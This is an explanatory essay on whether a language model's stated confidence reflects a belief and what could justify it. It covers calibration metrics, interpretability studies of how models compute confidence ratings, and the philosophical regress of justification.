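# What justifies the confidence a language model states

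## What does a language model's stated confidence mean, and what would justify it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large body of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Users can ask a model how sure it is of an answer, and will usually get a number back. A model's stated confidence is the part of its output that rates how likely its answer is to be correct, either as a probability or in words such as "fairly sure". Research papers often call it verbalized confidence.

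Suppose someone asks a model who directed the film *Fight Club*, and it answers "David Fincher" with 85% confidence. If the person asks why it said 85% and not 60%, the model will give an explanation, perhaps that reviews and credits regularly name Fincher and that the remaining 15% allows for a mix-up. The explanation may be sensible, but it comes from the same process that produced the answer and the number, and so far nothing shows that reviews, credits or the risk of a mix-up influenced the number.

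Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, describes a real conversation of this kind. When asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, ChatGPT answered Malabo with 99% confidence, and attributed the remaining 1% to the government's plan to move the capital to Ciudad de la Paz. Freiberger had assumed that 99% was roughly how often "Malabo" followed the words "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is" in the training text. ChatGPT rejected that account and described the number as a qualitative estimate reached by "reasoning". Either account might be right. Asking the model again only produces more text of the same sort, so the model's training is a better place to look.

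### What training leaves in the model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. Early in training, the predictions are close to random. A loss function penalises the model more the further its probabilities are from a distribution that puts all the probability on the token that actually came next (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, slightly to lower the penalty. Training on trillions of tokens produces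 a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so it might add "David" and then "Fincher".

A base model continues text, and developers use post-training to make it answer questions helpfully. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples to recognise instructions and respond to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and developers train the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Developers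 can also reward answers that an automatic check finds correct. Two kinds of training therefore shape an assistant's "85%", one that rewards predicting what people wrote and one that rewards responses that people preferred or that passed an automatic check.

Most leading developers publish little about their training runs, but the chip company AMD has made public the data, code and intermediate versions of Instella-MoE, a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the model was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, then on about 100 billion more with a focus on science and reasoning, before fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

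Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its training text such a model could keep. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of models in the GPT family at about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure comes from experiments on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to Instella-MoE is speculative, but it would give about 58 billion bits, or about 0.008 bits per token of training text. Without compression, identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 128,896 takes about 17 bits, so the weights can hold only a small part of the training text.

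OpenAI's stronger claim, that its models keep no copies of their training data, does not hold for language models in general. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reproduced the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, over more than 300 pages. That is far longer than the match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, that researchers normally require before they infer that a model has memorized a passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appear to hold most of several books, while other models hold much less.

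A model's weights keep patterns and some passages from the training text, but no record of where they came from. A film encyclopedia and a joke on a forum both adjust the same set of numbers. An assistant with web search can cite pages it has just retrieved, but a model that answers from its weights alone cannot look up how many independent documents named Fincher, or who wrote them, so it has no list of consulted references that could make 85% a better number than 60%. Attribution methods try to reconstruct the sources afterwards by finding the training examples that most influenced an output. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider these methods less mature than the methods for measuring calibration.

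### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers use "a model's confidence" to mean several things, including the number the model states. Keeling and Street sort the techniques for measuring confidence into three groups, and the *Fight Club* question can illustrate all three.

Stated confidence is the easiest to obtain. The experimenter asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film and reads the reply. In multiple-choice tests, the experimenter can ask about every option. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models rate their confidence in each option from 0 to 1, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1.

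Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text, and it requires no remark about confidence at all. The experimenter writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability of "True" as the next token. For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the question x and the tokens before it:

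p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product of the word probabilities shrinks quickly with length. For fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, it is about 0.000014, even though each word was likely. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which is 0.8 in this case.

Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples in which a model gives the same answer. If 95 of 100 samples name Fincher, agreement is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" should count as the same answer, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) converts each response into the answer it expresses before comparing the answers.

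The evidence suggests that these three measures do not track the same thing. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that in five small Qwen2.5 models, raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with answer agreement or with signals from inside the network (0.086, where 1 would be perfect). Stated confidence was also inconsistent across three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. Correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When a model had put its confidence at 90 or higher, it still passed 27% of the time. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

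Token probability and answer agreement also have weaknesses. Token probability can depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Answer agreement can mislead because a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found a few cases of this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They drew three extra samples for each of 100 trivia questions, and all three supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

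There is also no settled ranking of these confidence measures. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that token probabilities matched accuracy best and stated numbers matched it worst on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. In the trivia test of Meyer and colleagues, however, stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different criteria, since matching accuracy is not the same as separating right answers from wrong ones.

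### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of success. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

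The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The computation sorts the answers into groups, or bins, for instance everything from 80% up to 90%. In each bin it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

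ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are right and confₘ their average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The formula ignores the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models and several sets of questions, they found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of nine points.

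The Brier score takes the answers one by one. It comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed a long dispute over what makes a forecast good. In the form now common for right-or-wrong answers, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

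BS = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for a single answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports its actual probability. But one answer is little evidence of whether 85% or 60% was the better confidence to state. Fincher did direct *Fight Club*, so 85% scores 0.0225 and 60% scores 0.16, but 99% would have scored better than either. Had the answer been wrong, 85% would have scored 0.7225 and 60% only 0.36.

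The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

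Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same eight right. Model A states 80% confidence in every answer, while Model B states 95% in the eight right answers and 10% in the two wrong ones.

| | Confidence when right (8) | Confidence when wrong (2) | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1 |

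All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its calibration error is 0. Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.05 on eight answers and 0.10 on the other two, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. But Model B has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score. Its squared errors are 0.0025 on eight answers and 0.01 on two, an average of 0.004, while Model A's are 0.04 on eight and 0.64 on two, an average of 0.16. Model B is less well calibrated but more informative, because its users can tell which two answers to check, while Model A's users know only that about two need checking. Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for everything, Model B's average confidence would be 78% against 80% accuracy, and its calibration error would fall to 0.02 without any change in its answers.

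A decomposition from meteorology explains the difference in Brier scores. The score equals a calibration term (like the calibration error, but with squared gaps), minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it is the same for both models, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. Model B scores 0.004 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.004, because its resolution cancels the uncertainty and leaves only the small calibration term.

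Real models can behave like Model A. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the extreme case, a calibration error of zero with an AUROC of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version. They turned the five-label ratings into probabilities and compared them with answer agreement on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The ratings had a lower calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After calibration, the ratings stayed close to the overall success rate, never rising above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. They still did better than a constant 28%, which would have had a Brier score of about 0.202.

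### Belief, accuracy and justification

Even if a model did well on every one of these measures, we could still ask what makes 85% the reasonable number for this answer. That is a question about epistemic justification, the philosophical term for what makes a belief, or a degree of confidence, reasonable or well supported and not merely lucky. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right believes the correct time, but only by luck. Philosophers disagree about what justification is, for instance whether believers must be able to give reasons for their beliefs or only need a reliable way of forming them.

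We should therefore ask separately whether the 85% reports a belief, whether it tracks accuracy, and whether anything justifies it, because a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the others.

Whether a model's stated confidence is well calibrated is a separate question from whether it expresses a belief. A credence is a degree of belief, which is a state of the believer rather than a number it gives, and it is unclear whether language models have credences. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a useful number. An engineer who wants warning of likely errors can train a model until its numbers are well calibrated, and they will serve that purpose whether or not they reflect credences. The model might, for example, reproduce the numbers a well-calibrated person would give. Conversely, people can sincerely report 95% confidence and be right only 70% of the time.

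A model's stated confidence can also be accurate without being justified. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a perfectly calibrated model can still violate epistemic norms, because its prose may sound equally assured whether its confidence is high or low. This objection is fair when the reader never sees the confidence score, but weaker when the model includes the number in its answer. Model A is a harder case, because a one-line program that prints "80%" without reading the question would have matched its record on those ten questions, with a calibration error of zero, even though nothing about any particular question would have supported the program's number. A belief can also be justified but inaccurate. A doctor who trusts a laboratory test with a long record of good results has a justified belief even on a day when the batch is faulty.

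The one-line program also shows that asking whether a confidence is justified can mean asking about the user or about the model. Someone who knows that eight in ten answers in a quiz are right has good reason to be 80% confident in another answer drawn from it, whether or not the program prints anything. The program itself has no reasons. A user's justification for relying on a number can rest on the model's test record, how closely the present question resembles the test questions, and what else the user knows. The model's own justification, if it can have one, would have to come from what it learned in training and how it reached a figure such as 85% from that.

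Conversely, a model's 85% might be an excellent summary of everything written about *Fight Club*, but a user who has never seen a test of that model's calibration would still have little reason to take the number at face value. Many users are in that position. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

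A user who has a record of a model's past answers may be justified in a confidence other than the one the model states. A careful reader who knows that a group of models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy would lower their stated confidence, but not by nine points on every question, because Michael and colleagues found the same models underconfident on easy questions. With a detailed enough record, the reader could even justify 85% rather than 60% by pointing out that, on similar questions, about 85% of the answers this model gave at 85% confidence were right, and about 60% of those it gave at 60%. That explanation doesn't refer to Fincher or to anything the model has read, and it would be just as good if the model had no beliefs. If the model is to have its own reason for 85%, that reason has to start from the text it learned from.

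## Does the stated number report a belief inside the model?

A researcher who writes that a model is 85% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* may mean that the model's degree of belief is 0.85, or only that some test produced that number. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally, as claims about the model's degree of belief. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that the usual tests may not measure these accurately, so many published statements about models' confidence could be false even if models do have degrees of belief.

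### The claim that models have credences

"85% confident" doesn't work well as shorthand for a token probability, although reading it that way would let researchers avoid claiming that the model literally has confidence. A token probability concerns which piece of text comes next, whereas researchers attribute confidence about films, illnesses and arithmetic. Researchers also seem to want more than a useful number. Keeling and Street point out that many want honest models, and a model can only be honest about its confidence if it has some. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, warned in 2022 that a calibrated model might simply be imitating a calibrated person.

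Keeling and Street take a credence to be a state that, together with the believer's goals, causes behaviour. A computer could have credences if functionalism is true, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist about credences can still deny that models are conscious.

The evidence that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is mixed. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because training on human writing would teach it to talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. Some abilities seem to require beliefs. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout correctly might have degrees of confidence about where things are, but learned regularities in text might also explain its performance. Researchers have also trained small classifiers,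 called probes, that use a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't show the model has credences. The activity might only mark sentences as true or false, without any degree of confidence, and desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions.

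A language model's training objective cannot settle whether it has beliefs, though some sceptics argue that it has none because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this argument the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction rather than true belief but, as a by-product, produced people who track the truth in some areas. Neither response shows that models do have beliefs.

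### Why the usual measures may miss a credence

Because software draws a model's tokens at random, a model with a credence of 0.85 might print 85% in one run and 70% in the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence. This is a good reason not to treat one report as exact, but people's reports vary in a similar way, and noisy reports can still be informative. Keeling and Street allow that if most of a hundred reports fell between 93% and 97%, an experimenter could plausibly infer a credence of around 95%.

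Answer agreement averages out some of that chance, but it depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. The model first computes a raw score xₖ for each token k, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model gives "Fincher" a score of 2 and "Coppola" a score of 0. It answers "Fincher" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2, though the model hasn't changed. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the model could sample only "Fincher", so agreement would be 100%.

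Keeling and Street partly answer their own objection by arguing that a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction is not arbitrary, because software then samples directly from the distribution the model learned in training. (This reply suits base models best, since post-training changes the probabilities for reasons other than predicting text.) But they still see no mechanism by which a model's credence in an answer would determine how often it gives that answer. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film would probably name him every time they were asked, not 70 times out of a hundred.

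A model assigns token probabilities to pieces of text, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition, the claim that a sentence expresses. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" and "Absolutely" a combined 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" 0.08. Treating the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.60 but ignores the other ways to agree. Including those gives 0.70, but then the credences in the claim and its denial add up to 0.80 when they should add up to 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 fixes this and gives 0.875, but it discards "Probably" along with "triangle", even though "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it, because that would require combining how likely the word is with how much confidence it expresses. Rewording the question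 as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the probabilities, even though the proposition stays the same.

The three measures share these weaknesses because token probabilities determine how often the model gives each answer and each report. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence of a credence than agreement between independent tests. The measures may still be informative, but no known formula turns any of them into a credence.

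### What would count as a belief

In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system has from the system's own uncertainty. Someone may be completely sure that aliens live on a distant planet when their evidence leaves the question open. Conversely, someone may doubt that they could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they could. Rosa also imagines a network that sorts product reviews into sincere and sarcastic. The people who labelled its training examples disagreed about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", yet the network may classify such a review as sincere without being uncertain itself. Similarly, a model's training text could contain conflicting claims about who directed a film while the model names one director every time.

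Rosa argues that a stored number must also have the right effects to be the system's own uncertainty. A system that assigns 0.9 to a claim should assign 0.1 to its negation. Rosa describes a program that stores a probability of 0.96 for a claim but prints the claim as plain fact, because it is programmed to do so for any probability above 0.95. Rosa favours denying that this program is uncertain at all, rather than calling it uncertain inside and certain in its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a model that prints "85%" but otherwise treats the answer as settled would not be 85% confident. Some uncertainty does not come in degrees. Rosa gives the example of a pupil who wonders which planet is the largest before she has learned the names of any planets. A model might be uncertain in this way without having a credence of 0.85 in anything.

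Economists can find out people's credences by offering them bets, or by paying them according to a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But experimenters can read and alter every number inside an open model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state and judging how belief-like it is by four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

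Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should get right, such as well-known facts. Coherence requires it to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Uniformity requires the same kind of state to work across different topics, such as cities, numbers and films. Use requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text. For example, if an experimenter pushes the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

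A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes of a kind that Azaria and Mitchell had developed, which told true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Millière and Buckner add that reading information off a network shows only that the information is there. To show that the network relies on it, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether the network's behavior changes.

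### How one model arrives at a rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of that kind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma first answered trivia questions. It then received each question again with its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer, without any reasoning, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The team wanted to know whether the model computes the rating when the request arrives or has already computed it while processing the answer.

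A model like Gemma represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers (Gemma has 62). At each position, the model can use earlier tokens but not later ones. The request for a rating comes after the line break that follows the answer, so it cannot affect the activations at that line break. If those activations contain a rating, the model must have formed it without any request.

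The team began with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations. They found the pattern by averaging the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracting the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern should reflect confidence and not correctness. Adding it at the line break raised ratings on other questions and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

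Steering shows that a change at the line break can move the rating, but not that the line break normally supplies it. To test that, the team used patching. They first removed the information in highly rated answers by replacing the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which sent the ratings to the bottom of the scale. Then they restored the original activations at one position and one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. They also tried the reverse, called noising, in which they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an uninformative average. This partly disrupted the ratings, while the same change one token later did not.

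The line-break activations might still encode the content of the answer, which the model then uses to produce the rating. To rule this out, the team swapped activations between different questions. Giving a highly rated answer the line-break activations of a poorly rated one lowered its rating, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a poorly rated answer. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect.

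Finally, the team cut the links through which one position draws on another. Cutting the final colon off from the question and the answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting an irrelevant link did, so Gemma does not seem to compute the rating from scratch at that point. But the line break is not the rating's only source either. Cutting all later tokens off from the answer changed 70% of ratings, while cutting them off from the line break changed only 20%. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored rating the dominant mechanism in these settings, but the figures are stronger evidence that it exists than that it is dominant.

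The stored rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the extra 38% may come from things that have little to do with truth, such as how familiar a name looks.

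The main pattern held on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though some effects were weaker. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, adding noise to the line break had no effect, probably because the reasoning text contained the same information. Gemma's ratings were also somewhat unstable. The ratings it gave while answering had a correlation of 0.63 with those it gave when shown the same answers later, even though the team had switched off random sampling. Random sampling, Keeling and Street's objection to single reports, is therefore not the only source of variation in the ratings.

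### Whether the rating follows the truth

A state inside the model can drive the rating without being a good guide to accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked separately for signals of confidence and accuracy in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models try each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations at the end of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual success. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

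Each probe picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy direction and the confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar found much the same result when they allowed ten directions for each quantity. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

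Steering a model along a confidence direction also changes the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar steered Mistral 7B at different strengths, and its average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 23% to 99%, compared with 65% without steering. They conclude that poor calibration comes from a failure to read out information the model already has.

The near-zero figure behind that conclusion depends on the method and the task. When Miao and Ungar defined the directions by comparing average activations instead of fitting probes, the directions were partly aligned (up to 0.26) if the model only rated its chances, but opposed (down to −0.63) if it also solved the problem in the same response. They built a steering direction by varying the instructions, in one case telling the model "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities", so that direction may partly reflect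 instruction-following. And the accuracy probe may simply detect hard questions rather than a belief about a particular answer.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the components that inflate stated confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones and measured how the model's preference for high ratings changed. The preference fell sharply in some cases, and the team traced which parts of the network were responsible. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections reproduced most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Within each model, many of the same components appeared for three sets of questions.

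It seems odd that a correct answer would lower a model's confidence. To see whether correctness mattered, the team tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives the average change in the gap between the model's raw scores for high and low ratings.

| Replacement for the wrong answer | Example | Average change |
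|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered confidence by a similar amount. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. They also share only about three of their top ten with the components that retrieve facts. But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, they found different components, with none of the same top ten. Another part of the network may therefore respond to whether an answer is true.

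### A belief, an imitation or a useful signal

All three studies trace stated confidence to internal states that experimenters can find and change. They differ on how closely those states follow the truth: Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while the other two teams found signals largely detached from accuracy. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different situations. Gemma rated finished answers, whereas Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before they had an answer to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues concentrated on confident mistakes, where the rating had already failed to match accuracy. Gemma is also more than three times the size of the other teams' main models. A more direct comparison would fit an accuracy probe at Gemma's line break and check whether the stored rating lies along the same direction.

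The states behind stated confidence meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard fairly well, because similar components and directions work across subjects. Their accuracy is middling, and their coherence looks weak in small models, since ratings in different formats agreed little in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues. The evidence on use is narrow. Changing the state changes the rating, but a belief should affect more than the answer to "how sure are you?". An assistant that is only 60% confident that a file is safe to delete, for example, should be more inclined to check first. Kumaran and colleagues cite related work on steering a model's decisions to abstain from answering, which is closer to what the standard requires. For now, the evidence supports an internal rating of answers better than a credence. All these models are far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, which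 may work differently.

The stated number may therefore still be an imitation. If a model imitates a calibrated person, its numbers should tend to follow what people find easy or hard, whereas if it reports its own state, they should follow what the model itself gets right or wrong. Questions on which models do much better or much worse than people could separate the two. Miao and Ungar's result is closer to what one would expect from imitation, since the model made little use of its own accuracy signal when it stated a number. Gemma's stored rating is harder to interpret, because imitation would also need some internal state to produce it. In the extreme case, imitation and self-report differ little, because a model imitating a calibrated speaker with exactly its own strengths and gaps would have to keep track of them.

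A number can be useful without reporting any belief. Miao and Ungar used their probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, then steered the model until its stated confidence roughly matched the estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut Mistral 7B's expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03. The probe determined the number and the steering made the model print it, so it would be strange to call the result a sincere report. A user could still rely on it the way people rely on a barometer, which needs a good record and no sign of a fault but doesn't need reasons for its reading.

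If a stated confidence doesn't report a credence, the model has no belief to justify, and only the user's reliance on the number needs defending. If it does report one, passing all four standards would not show that the credence is justified. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable but chose accuracy instead, because reasonableness is much harder to test. A model's credence about Fincher could therefore meet their standards and be right without it being clear whether the model had any good reason for it.

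## Where can the chain of reasons for a confidence level stop?

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.85 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a user asks for its reasons. The model replies that many pages in its training text list Fincher as the director. When the user asks why those pages deserve trust, it replies that reviews and reference works are rarely wrong about directors. When the user asks how it knows that, it mentions its high scores on tests of film knowledge. But the scores mean little unless the tests' answer keys are correct, and whoever wrote the keys may have relied on the same reference works.

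Philosophers call this the regress of justification, the problem that each reason seems to need a further reason. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace it to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. The argument has four premises:

1. A confidence level is justified only if there is a good reason for it.
2. A reason is good only if it is itself justified, so it needs a further reason.
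3. No reason can support itself, either directly or by way of other reasons.
4. A chain of reasons that never ends cannot justify anything.

If all four premises are true, no confidence level is justified. The first two prevent the chain of reasons from stopping, the third from looping back, and the fourth from going on forever. Sceptics accept the conclusion. Foundationalists reject premise 2, because they think some starting points need no further reason. Coherentists reject premise 3, and infinitists reject premise 4. Reliabilists reject premise 1, because they think a belief can be justified by how it came about, even if the believer has no reason to offer.

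A chain of reasons, traced backwards, must reach a reason with no further reason behind it, return to one already passed, or go on forever through new ones. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) includes a proof of this for any diagram in which arrows run from reasons to the things they support. The proof doesn't depend on what "justifies" means, so it doesn't show which of the three is acceptable.

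When a model says it is 85% confident that Fincher directed the film, the user can ask for a reason to think that he did, and for a reason to put the number at 85% rather than 60% or 99%. Reviews that name Fincher are a reason to favour him over Sofia Coppola, but someone who is 60% sure and someone who is 99% sure could both cite them. Defending the number requires a different kind of fact, such as how often reviews name the wrong director. The user can then ask how likely it is that 85% is the right probability, how likely that second estimate is to be right, and so on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that an endless series of probabilities about probabilities is formally equivalent to an endless chain of reasons, so both requests lead to the same kind of regress.

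But the user's questions may set too high a standard. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, distinguishes justifying a belief, by giving an argument for it, from being justified in holding it. The way a colleague looks and talks may justify you in thinking they are angry, even if you can't say which cues you relied on. Similarly, a model's credence could be justified even if the model explains it badly. A good explanation doesn't prove that the credence is justified either, since the model may have produced it only because the user asked.

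### Starting points that need no reason

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. For people, the usual candidates are beliefs that come from perception. If you seem to see a tree and have no reason to distrust your eyes, you are justified in believing there is a tree in front of you without first proving that eyesight is reliable. It is less clear what could play this role for a language model.

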